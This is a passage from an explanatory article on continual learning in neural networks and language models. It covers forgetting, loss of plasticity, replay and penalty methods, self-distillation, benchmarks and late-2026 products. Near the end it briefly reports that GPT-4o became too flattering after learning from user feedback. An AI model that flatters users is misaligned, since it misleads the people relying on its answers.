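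In the second month, builders close the short cut, and every trip takes 3 minutes by lift alone. Training raises the lift weight to 3 but leaves the short-cut weight at 1, because that weight has no effect on the error when nobody takes the short cut. When the short cut reopens, the network predicts 3 + 1 = 4 minutes for the original trip instead of 2.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have been right in both months, so the network could have done both tasks. But training on the second month's data alone did not steer it toward those weights. Large networks forget in the same way, because each weight contributes to many abilities and training adjusts it to reduce only the current loss. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add that forgetting occurs when a new task needs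 internal representations very different from those the earlier tasks needed.

### Replay, penalties and separate modules

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. If the robot's network sees a few first-month trips during the second month, training leads it to 3 and −1. The brain seems to do something similar when it repeats recent patterns of activity during sleep. But the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks, and Zuffer and colleagues note that keeping old data can raise privacy problems, for instance in healthcare. A generative network can imitate the old data instead, but developers then have to train that network too.

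Replay, which means training on stored past data, is hard to beat. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a simple method called GDumb outperformed many sophisticated ones on standard tests. GDumb just keeps a balanced sample of past data and trains a new network on it when someone needs a prediction.

A developer who can't keep old data can penalise changes to important weights. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. It trains on the new task with the loss

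L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θ stands for all the weights, and L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task. θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, so the squared term measures how far the weight has moved since. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which is large if a small change to the weight would greatly change the network's predictions on the old task. λ sets how important protecting the old task is relative to learning the new one.

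Suppose second-month trips also pass a new security gate, which has its own weight, starting at 0. The network needs to add 2 minutes to its prediction for these trips. Ordinary training would add 1 minute to the lift's weight and 1 to the gate's, so the prediction for the original trip would rise from 2 to 3. First-month trips didn't pass the gate, so its weight has an F of 0 and the penalty doesn't restrict it. With the penalty, training adds both minutes to the gate's weight, and the prediction for the original trip stays correct at 2.

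Without the gate, the penalty works badly. Let λ and both values of F be 1, and let L_new be half the squared error. The lift weight settles at 2, halfway between its old value of 1 and the correct value of 3. The network predicts 3 minutes for the old trip and 2 for the new one, and each prediction is wrong by a minute. Because the penalty treats each weight separately, training misses the solution in which one weight compensates for the other.

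Modular methods use different network weights for different tasks. Progressive Networks add a new set of layers for every task, with connections from the older layers. PackNet keeps the network's size fixed. After each task, it removes the least important weights, freezes the rest and uses the freed space for the next task. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that also keeps task-specific knowledge and is meant to make better use of it in later tasks.

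| Remedy | Memory | Computation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples, or a network that imitates them | Training on old data again | Privacy, and a growing store |
| Elastic weight consolidation | An old value and an importance score for each weight | Calculating the scores after each task | Fewer weights can change freely as tasks accumulate |
| Progressive Networks | New layers for every task | Grows with the number of tasks | The network never stops growing |
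| PackNet | A record of which weights belong to which task | Removing weights and retraining after each task | Space runs out, and the network has to know which task it faces |

Penalties tend to fail when new categories keep arriving and the network has to choose among all of them without knowing which task an example comes from. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports a consensus that networks of modest size essentially need replay in this situation.

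### Two thousand pairs of pictures

None of these remedies guarantees that the network can still learn. Researchers had seen hints for years that networks can lose this ability. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) mentions one, "primacy bias", a finding that early learning can harm later learning in reinforcement learning, but notes that earlier papers had not directly demonstrated loss of plasticity in continual learning.

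Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the final version of that study, set out to demonstrate loss of plasticity with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. The 1,000 categories they used allow about half a million such pairs. For each task, a network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well.

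The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it had lost much of its ability to learn, whatever the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights. An earlier draft of the study reported a fall from 89% to 77%. Depending on the step size, the network's accuracy ended up either below or only slightly above that of a linear network, which has no layers between the pixels and the answer. The linear network can't decline in this experiment because its only weights are the output weights, which the procedure resets before every task.

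Dohare and colleagues ran a second test in which the tasks built on one another. An 18-layer network learned to recognise five categories of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Up to 40 categories, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, so earlier learning helped at first. By 100 categories, it was 5% less accurate than the fresh network. Forgetting can't explain that gap, since the network kept training on the old images.

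### An ant that forgets how to walk

In reinforcement learning, an agent's data changes whenever its behaviour does, even if the world stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to move forwards with PPO, the algorithm that Bowling and Elelimy used for their swimmer. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor, so the ant had to change how it walked.

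PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Part of the cause was Adam, the method PPO uses to update weights, which can make a huge update after one unusually large error signal. Better settings for Adam helped, but performance still fell with each change after the first two.

PPO also failed when the friction never changed. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, the typical length of such experiments, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Dohare and colleagues think the agent forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't learn another.

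### What changes inside the network

A new network and a worn-out one differ only in their weights. Training begins with small random weights, and Dohare and colleagues looked for useful properties of that starting point that disappear over time. They used a cheaper test for this, a sequence of 800 tasks in which a network identifies handwritten digits after a different scrambling of the pixels each time. They found three changes that accompany the decline:

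- **Inactive units.** A unit is one of the small calculators that make up a layer. The most common kind adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. If the total is negative for every image, the unit always outputs 0, and training can't adjust its incoming weights because small changes to them make no difference. With one step size, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks.
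- **Growing weights.** The average size of the weights rose steadily. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. A step short enough for the steep directions is then too short for the shallow ones, so learning slows down.
- **Less varied features.** Many units ended up carrying nearly the same information. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is the share of a layer's activity along its kth independent direction. Four equal directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

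It's less clear that these changes cause the decline. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse but left all three measures much the same. Dohare and colleagues accept that there must be other causes.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change. Continual backpropagation does the same calculation and also replaces a few little-used units with new random ones. After each update, it goes through these steps in every layer:

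1. **Score the units.** A unit's utility depends on the size of its output h and of its outgoing weights w. The rule is: new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. If a unit has a utility of 0.1, an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2, its new utility is 0.099 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.102.
2. **Exclude young units.** Only units older than a maturity threshold can be replaced. The threshold was 100 updates for the pairs of pictures and 10,000 for the ant.
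3. **Count towards a replacement.** The replacement rate is the fraction of mature units to replace per update. With 512 mature units and a rate of 0.00001, the count rises by 0.00512 each time, so it passes 1 after about 200 updates.
4. **Reset the least useful unit.** When the count passes 1, the mature unit with the lowest utility gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights, utility and age become 0, and the count drops by 1.

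Because the outgoing weights start at 0, the new unit doesn't disturb what the network has learned. Training can then increase those weights if the unit is useful. Without the maturity threshold, the new unit would be replaced next because its utility is 0.

This method worked best on the pairs of pictures, and it removed the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 categories. For the ant, Dohare and colleagues combined it with a little weight decay, because otherwise the results depended too much on the settings. With both, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps when friction was constant.

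However, the method doesn't prevent forgetting. Its utility score reflects only current data, so it may replace a unit that would be useful again if an old task returned. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score that would account for how useful each unit was in the past.

### Simpler remedies

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, pulls every weight towards 0. Shrink and Perturb does this too and adds a little random noise to the weights. Dohare and colleagues compared these and several other methods:

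| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | Kept improving over at least 5,000 pairs of pictures, but lost some plasticity on the scrambled digits |
| Shrink and Perturb | Almost no loss on the scrambled digits, but only with the right amount of noise |
| Online normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs | Better than ordinary training at first, and worse later |
| Dropout | Worse than ordinary training |
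| Resetting the whole network for each task | No decline, but no benefit from earlier learning |

The last remedy, starting with a fresh network for each task, was only slightly less accurate than continual backpropagation on the pairs of pictures. But it learned more slowly, and on the 5,000th task it needed about 125 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while continual backpropagation needed ten. A full reset is a bigger setback in reinforcement learning. An agent that has stored a lot of experience can retrain on it, but one with little or no stored experience has to learn from scratch.

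Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning needs a source of randomness. Their results don't fully support this, because weight decay adds no randomness yet kept the network learning through thousands of image tasks. Their reinforcement learning results support the conclusion better. Weight decay alone had to be ten times as strong there, which left agents stuck with mediocre behaviour, and it still didn't prevent one simulated walker's performance from declining.

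### Larger networks

Dohare and colleagues estimate that a convincing test for loss of plasticity takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network, which ruled out testing language models in 2024. They did vary the size of the digit network from 100 to 10,000 units per layer. The smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some within 150 tasks.

Pretraining on a large amount of data seems to reduce forgetting. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that a frozen pretrained network with a simple classifier on top can sometimes rival elaborate methods. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train large pretrained robot models on one task after another, adjusting only a small set of added weights. This approach caused little forgetting and often outperformed more sophisticated methods. But these results are weak evidence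 about what would happen over thousands of tasks, and Dohare and colleagues don't expect loss of plasticity to matter much when a pretrained model learns only a few new things.

### FAME: one network to learn and one to remember

Restarting a network from scratch preserves its ability to learn but discards what it has learned. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAME, a method developed mainly at the University of Alberta that avoids this loss by using two networks. A "fast learner" learns the current task, and a "meta learner" stores what the agent has learned across all tasks. The design follows a theory of memory in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex gradually absorbs the results.

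When a new task begins, FAME briefly tries three starting points for the fast learner: the previous fast learner, the meta learner and a random network. It normally continues with whichever earns the most reward. Near the end of the task, it stores a small share of the situations and actions, about 1–2% of the task's data in some experiments. The meta learner then trains on the stored examples from every task so far, so FAME is partly a replay method.

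The aim of that last step is to minimise forgetting, which Sun and colleagues define as

Σ_s μ_old(s) × d(π_new(·|s), π_old(·|s)).

The term d measures how much the agent's policy π has changed in situation s, and μ_old(s) is how often the old policy visited s. If the robot used to spend 90% of its time in a corridor and 10% by the lift, a change in its behaviour in the corridor counts nine times as much as the same change by the lift. If the weights came from the new policy's visits instead, a robot that no longer enters the corridor could forget how to cross it without affecting the score.

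Sun and colleagues tested two versions of FAME on sequences of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table gives the average success rate on all ten tasks at the end of the sequence. "Transfer" compares success while learning each task with that of a fresh network, and a score of 0 means there was no difference. "Forgetting" is the average drop in success on a task between the end of training on it and the end of the sequence.

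| Method | Final success | Transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network for each task | 9.3% | 0 | 0.710 |
| Continued training of one network | 3.7% | −0.265 | 0.427 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | −0.194 | 0 |
| FAME, first version | 73.3% | 0.022 | 0.073 |
| FAME, second version | 76.7% | −0.003 | 0.023 |

A fresh network's final score is roughly what one would expect if it could do only the last of the ten tasks. Continued training does even worse, because the network also learns each new task less well than a fresh one would. PackNet forgets nothing, but its frozen weights seem to hinder new learning. FAME remembers nearly everything but learns new tasks no faster than a fresh network.

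FAME's success here therefore comes from memory, and its choice of starting points helps explain how it stays able to learn. In a test with three simple video games, it started from the meta learner 95.1% of the time when it had seen the game before, and it more often chose a random network when the game was new. This means it uses resets to preserve plasticity, but only when old knowledge doesn't help. Sun and colleagues' main comparisons don't include continual backpropagation, so it's unclear which method keeps an agent learning better over the long term.

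In the paper's results, PackNet forgets less than FAME, and on variants of the game *Space Invaders* continued training transfers slightly better, at 0.65 compared with FAME's 0.63. Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作*, a Chinese-language interview with the paper's two lead authors from September 2026, nevertheless reports that FAME leads on performance, transfer and forgetting. FAME also requires known task boundaries, and all the tasks must share the same kinds of observations and actions. Sun and colleagues leave removing these requirements to future work.

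### Are the tests too artificial?

Few real systems have to switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. These switches could exaggerate loss of plasticity, and tasks that rarely return make remembering look useless. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their picture tasks are unsuitable for studying forgetting. They chose unrelated tasks to study plasticity by itself.

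They also found the decline under gentler conditions. In one experiment, the inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time, and a network with five hidden units had to imitate one with 100. This is a small version of the big world hypothesis, since the learner can never represent the whole rule. Errors grew over time with all six kinds of unit they tried. The ant with constant friction is even better evidence, because its task never changed. It is still uncertain how much plasticity matters in practice. Behdin and colleagues point to deployed systems that keep learning, but their examples are successes and can't show how often networks lose the ability to learn.

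### Tuning over a whole lifetime

Lifetime tuning is a more serious problem for claims about remedies, because a deployed agent can't be tuned this way. Dohare and colleagues used average accuracy over all 5,000 picture tasks to choose the settings for continual backpropagation, weight decay, and Shrink and Perturb.

*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the group's argument against lifetime tuning, proposes a stricter test. Researchers may tune an agent only during the first k% of its life and must then keep its settings fixed. In one experiment, the agent catches falling objects for 10 million steps, while two parts of its view swap places every 10,000 steps. When k is 1, tuning covers the first 100,000 steps. DQN, a standard algorithm, learns quickly during those steps, but its performance then collapses.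 It also collapses in a pole-balancing task that never changes.

Short tuning favours settings that bring quick results. In the catching task, it selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning over the whole lifetime. In pole-balancing, it also selected less exploration. Several simple remedies did well under the same restriction, so agents tuned this way were not bound to fail.

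However, no remedy was best in every task. Layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs within each layer, was the most reliable in pole-balancing but failed in a grid world where the rewards for some objects kept switching between −1 and +2. Pulling the weights towards their initial values worked best in that grid world, but it worsened the performance of a simulated four-legged robot that had to switch from walking to running.

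Lifetime tuning strengthens the case against standard training, because if a network loses plasticity even with the best settings anyone can find in hindsight, poor tuning isn't the cause. But it weakens the case for a remedy, which may work only with settings nobody could have chosen in advance. The k% test also has a weakness, because its results depend on k. Mesbahi and colleagues say the tuning period should include some but not all of the changes an agent will face. This is easier to arrange in a simulation than in an office where nobody knows what will change next.

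## Language models that learn after training: tests and current practice

The delivery robot can learn only by changing its weights, but a language model can also use the text it reads. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stayed the same. Developers who want a released model to keep learning therefore have to decide whether to store each lesson in the context (the text the model reads before it answers), in an external memory or in the weights.

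### One lesson in three places

A model that answers questions about a company's database has to learn how the database is laid out. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The model has to learn, for example, that a column called "vrf" shows whether a review is verified, and that prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes some formats, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

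If the lesson stays in the context, the model has an exact record of every query and result, but it has to reread that record for each new question. If each question adds 3,000 tokens, the model reads 117,000 tokens of history before the last question and 2.34 million over all 40 questions. Providers can cache text the model has already read, which makes this cheaper. After the migration, the history contains both layouts, and the model has to infer which is current. A new session starts without this history.

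With an external memory, the model writes a note such as "electronics prices are in cents", and software puts the note back into the context when it seems relevant. The note is short, it survives the session, and a person can read or delete it. However, the model may leave out something it later needs, and the software may fetch the wrong note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that irrelevant and misleading notes become a bigger problem as the memory grows. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) raises the concern that a coding agent will apply a repair rule for one kind of bug to another kind, so the agent has to decide which tasks should use each skill.

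Once a lesson is in the weights, the model doesn't need to look anything up or read extra text. But training can damage other abilities, and after the migration nobody can simply delete the old layout from the weights. If other companies use the same model, they get the lesson too. Developers can avoid sharing lessons this way by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each company can have its own set. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the memory used by one set to that used by a short iPhone video.

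| Place | What it keeps | What can get lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | An exact record | Everything, when the session ends | Rereading a growing history |
| External memory | Selected notes | Details the model didn't write down | Finding the right note and removing old ones |
| Weights | A changed tendency to answer | Other abilities | Training and testing the model again |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes all three with one formula,

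(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where θ stands for the weights, s for anything the system saves outside them, e for its experience and U for the rule that updates it. Most current products change only s. Researchers have nevertheless put a lot of work into changing θ safely.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The usual way to teach a model something new is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general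 knowledge and programming.

How much a model learns and forgets depends on the training settings, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As models got better at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was greatest in the maths experiment, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks.

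The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence,

Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y)/π(y)),

averaged over the prompts, where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the trained model's.

For example, suppose there are two correct ways to write a database query. The original model uses the first 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and gets the query wrong the other 20%. If training cuts the errors to 1% and keeps the two correct forms in their original ratio of 3 to 1, the divergence is about 0.43. If the company's example answers all use the second form, supervised fine-tuning might instead produce a model that uses the first form 1% of the time and the second 98% of the time, and gets the query wrong 1% of the time. This model has the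 same error rate, but its divergence is about 2.74.

Shenfeld and colleagues checked the idea on a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothes, which the network had also learned to recognise. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. They then worked out which correct labels would change the network least and trained on those. This supervised network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

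Reinforcement learning changes the model less, apparently because it trains on the model's own answers and makes the good ones more likely. A version that reinforced correct answers without penalising wrong ones kept the advantage, so the penalties don't seem to be what protects the model.

In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation, which is still a strong relationship but leaves room for other causes. The method also has a serious limitation for lessons like the database layout, because a model that has never come across the column name "vrf" is very unlikely to guess it. If all its attempts get a reward of 0, GRPO gives each an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing.

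### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach limits how much of the network can change. A memory layer is a large table of slots inside the network, and each piece of text makes the network read only a few of them. Jessy Lin and colleagues used this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They update only the slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely uses, which they choose with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

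score = share of the new text's reads that go to the slot × ln((B + 1)/(b + 1)).

B is the number of background batches of text, and b is the number in which the model reads the slot. With 999 background batches, a slot that gets 4% of the new reads and is read in nine of those batches scores 0.04 × ln(1000/10), or about 0.18. A slot that gets 10% of the new reads but is read in every background batch scores 0, because the model seems to need it for everything. Training would therefore change the first slot but not the second.

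After a model learned new facts, its score on an older set of factual questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, although it learned the new facts about equally well with all three. The original sparse memory method needs a network with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to existing models and again finds much less forgetting than with full fine-tuning, which made the models much worse at school-level maths.

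These experiments are about facts, and Lin and colleagues accept that looking facts up in documents is the natural solution at present. They hope their method will extend to other kinds of learning. It may be harder to find the right slots for a habit, such as checking units before adding up prices, because it applies to so many kinds of text.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Self-distillation uses the fact that a model often does better with an example in its context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a worked example. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions at each word toward the teacher's.

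Suppose the student has to name the column for verified reviews. It gives "verified" a probability of 0.8 and "vrf" 0.05, while the teacher, which has the example in its context, gives "vrf" 0.9. Training raises the student's probability for "vrf" toward 0.9, which stores the lesson in its weights, until it can name the column without the example. This doesn't require a reward, and the student still learns from its own answers, which is what protected models from forgetting in *RL's Razor*.

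Models trained with this method, called SDFT, learned new tasks better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning and forgot much less. One model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. But the student can learn only what the teacher picks up from the example. *iSDFT* (2026) also points out that SDFT treats the teacher's predictions as the final target rather than as a direction to move in, which favours new learning over preserving what the model already learned.

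In SDPO, a related method from January 2026, the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program. Jonas Hübotter and colleagues introduced it because an error message contains more information than a reward of 0. In the database example, the message "no such column: verified" identifies exactly which word was wrong.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

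Google researchers have tried building continual learning into a network's design. According to the publication Transformer, their Titans architecture puts a small memory module beside a larger core network. The core stays frozen, while the module updates its own weights whenever it reads something surprising.

*Nested Learning*, published by Ali Behrouz and colleagues in November 2025, treats a network as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each updated at its own rate. On this view, reading a prompt and training the weights are both learning, and they differ mainly in speed. The paper's architecture, Hope, combines a memory module that learns to modify its own update rule with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. If one block updated every 100 tokens and another every 10,000, a renamed database table could affect the fast block almost immediately, while the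 slow one would keep what the model knows about databases in general.

At sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did somewhat better on language and reasoning tests than standard transformers and Titans models of similar size. These models are small by current standards, and the tests are far too short to show whether such a model would still work well after months of use.

### Measuring what experience adds

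A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a system learned anything along the way, because it might have been good at them from the beginning. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every question. The difference in reward is the gain. They divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average without)/(maximum − average without).

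Suppose a model without memory uses 12 of its 15 queries on an average question, saving 20% of them. With memory of past questions, the same model uses 9 and saves 40%. If the maximum possible saving is 100%, the normalised gain is the actual improvement divided by the largest possible improvement, which is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

Besides the database, the test covers programming, radio signals, disease outbreaks, poker and sales forecasts. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable. These are six of the 12 systems, with costs averaged over the tasks:

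| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

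The best-performing system kept the whole history in its context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this works better than systems built to manage memory. The results support that clearly for ACE but much less clearly for Mem0, which matched full context at about the same cost when both used GPT-5.4. The margins of error for the top four systems also overlap.

*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk about the results, describes two different kinds of failure. An agent forecasting sales took the first feedback to mean that its forecast was too high, so it lowered it, then took the next feedback to mean that the new forecast was too low. Instead of using both rounds of feedback to choose a value in between, it returned to its original forecast. Another agent, working on disease studies, failed to revise its view because it dismissed the relevant information in its notepad as belonging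 to a different study.

Asawa and colleagues separate the ability to reuse old lessons from the ability to learn new ones by measuring gains after a task changes. The gain on the first question after a change reflects older lessons that still apply, while later gains also reflect new learning. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying lessons across a change. GPT-5.4 with full context carried over almost nothing, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

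Full context also had an advantage in these tests, because each task had only tens of questions and the history didn't grow very long. None of the systems updated its weights, so the ranking doesn't show whether weight updates would have done better.

Another benchmark, *AgentCL*, controls whether earlier tasks are useful for later ones. Some of its task sequences are designed so that later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. It compares these with ordinary sequences, where earlier work may not help. The comparison matters because an agent that gains nothing from an ordinary sequence may have a bad memory or may have had nothing useful to remember. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the sequences cover coding, research and reasoning about language.

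### New domains and changed facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared weight updates with other methods. It tested eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and distinguished two kinds of change. In one, the model moves to a new domain and should keep its old skills. In the other, the task stays the same but the facts change, so the model has to give up some of its old answers.

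In the test on new domains, the model trained on using software tools, then on financial questions, and finally on biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best version, improved the financial score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

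The results were very different for changed facts. The study trained the models on 500 facts that had changed between one monthly copy of Wikipedia and the next, and also tested them on facts that had stayed the same. On the unchanged facts, SDFT's F1 score, which measures how well answers match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA did best on the changed facts, with a final F1 of 0.24, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO was the best of the methods that change weights. It improved on the changed facts without a comparable loss on the unchanged ones, though its average gain was only 1.6 points.

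SDFT's poor result calls for some caution because the study changed the method. The study used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, whereas in the original method the teacher is given a worked example. A teacher that was never shown the new fact will pull the student back toward the old one. The study also describes SDPO as learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) expands the name as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, so the study's SDPO results may not apply to the original method either.

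The last experiment tested whether agents can build on their own earlier actions. An agent in a simulated Gmail might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. On three-step chains, a playbook of past lessons raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen-8B's success rate rose from 0% to 40.0% after training on successful examples, but these came from a stronger model rather than its own attempts. On ten-step chains, its success rate was 6.7%.

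### Where the learning signal comes from

In all these experiments, somebody supplied correct answers, example solutions or a score. A released model gets much less of this help, so it has to learn from what users do, the results of its actions or its own judgement.

Results are the most reliable of these when they exist. If a table is renamed, the old query fails with an error that shows something has changed. But if a model mistakes cents for dollars, the query runs normally and returns a total a hundred times too large. Nothing in the result marks it as wrong, so the model could easily save its mistake as a successful example.

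In the July study, models read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO's accuracy dropped because luck affects whether a prediction turns out right, however carefully it was made. SDFT, which kept the model close to its earlier version, reached about 62% accuracy on future years.

User reactions cover more situations, but they are harder to interpret. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays in which user feedback changes the workplace rules. In the first 30 days, the agent is told how its previous answer was marked each time it gets a new question. Few real users give feedback so consistently, and someone who closes the window may be satisfied or frustrated. Users can also be hostile. Transformer notes that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, people could easily teach it to be racist. Even well-meaning users can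 push a model in the wrong direction, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o became too flattering.

A model can also judge its own work, but this may reinforce its errors, as happened with majority votes on maths problems. For example, the agent that dismissed the right disease study would presumably have judged that decision correct.

Detailed feedback improved agents' results only modestly in *Continual Learning Exam*. An agent that fails an assignment gets comments based on criteria written by experts and can then try again. Across 17 combinations of model and software, this raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

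### What products do in late 2026

Most products store what they learn as text, and telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights. When Claude remembers something about a user, it reads from a separate database. Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, automatically summarise long conversations to fit them within the model's context window. *Continual Learning Exam* places Codex and Claude Cowork near the bottom of a five-level scale of learning ability because people design their procedures for saving memories and skills. The agents do have some choice over what to save.

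Cursor is the clearest exception. Besides Cursor Tab, it has updated its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning on data from real use, as often as every five hours. All users get the same new weights, so the model learns from its users as a group rather than adapting to each one. As of early October 2026, no leading AI company appears to have announced a general chatbot whose weights change with each user's conversations.

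Part of the reason is practical. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen mentions that updating weights often, or differently for different users, is expensive and technically difficult. Developers would also have to check each new version for safety. In the survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that using separate modules for each task can slow the model's answers slightly, which replay doesn't do.

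### Would a longer context be enough?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes, but disagrees with, the argument that weight updates might be unnecessary if a context could hold everything a worker learns in a job. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. On this argument, a model might instead read a record of those six months, and training it once to use the record well would serve billions of sessions.

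Someone who works 40 hours a week and reads or writes 10,000 words an hour gets through about 10 million words in six months. Transformer reports that several models have contexts of 1–2 million tokens, and a token is usually shorter than a word, so a full record of that text would not fit. Most of the record would be irrelevant to any one question, so retrieval could help, but finding the right parts is a problem that has to be solved.

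Patel's main objection is that having a record is different from having an ability. He thinks people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new situations. He also argues that training in simulators can't replace experience, because nobody can run a thousand copies of the same election or court case to find out which decision mattered. According to Patel, 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to answering users, and almost none of that use improves the model. The last claim is a little too strong, since companies do use some feedback to train later versions, but they collect it slowly and leave most of it out.

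Lampinen is less worried about forgetting than Patel or Transformer. He points out that large models go through several very different stages of training, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger pretrained models also tend to forget less, and forgotten skills are often easy to recover, though Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. For Lampinen, the main unsolved problem is getting models to use what they have learned to learn new things more easily, as a mathematician does with each new concept. Models can do this within a context, but there is no general method for keeping the benefit after that context ends.

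He sees two possible ways forward. Developers might combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when needed and gradually moves them into its weights through distillation. Or they might have to remove the sharp boundary between context and weights, since brains learn at every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. Hope's blocks, which update at different speeds, are an attempt at the second.

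In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that it needed solving, because he thought larger systems would eventually produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

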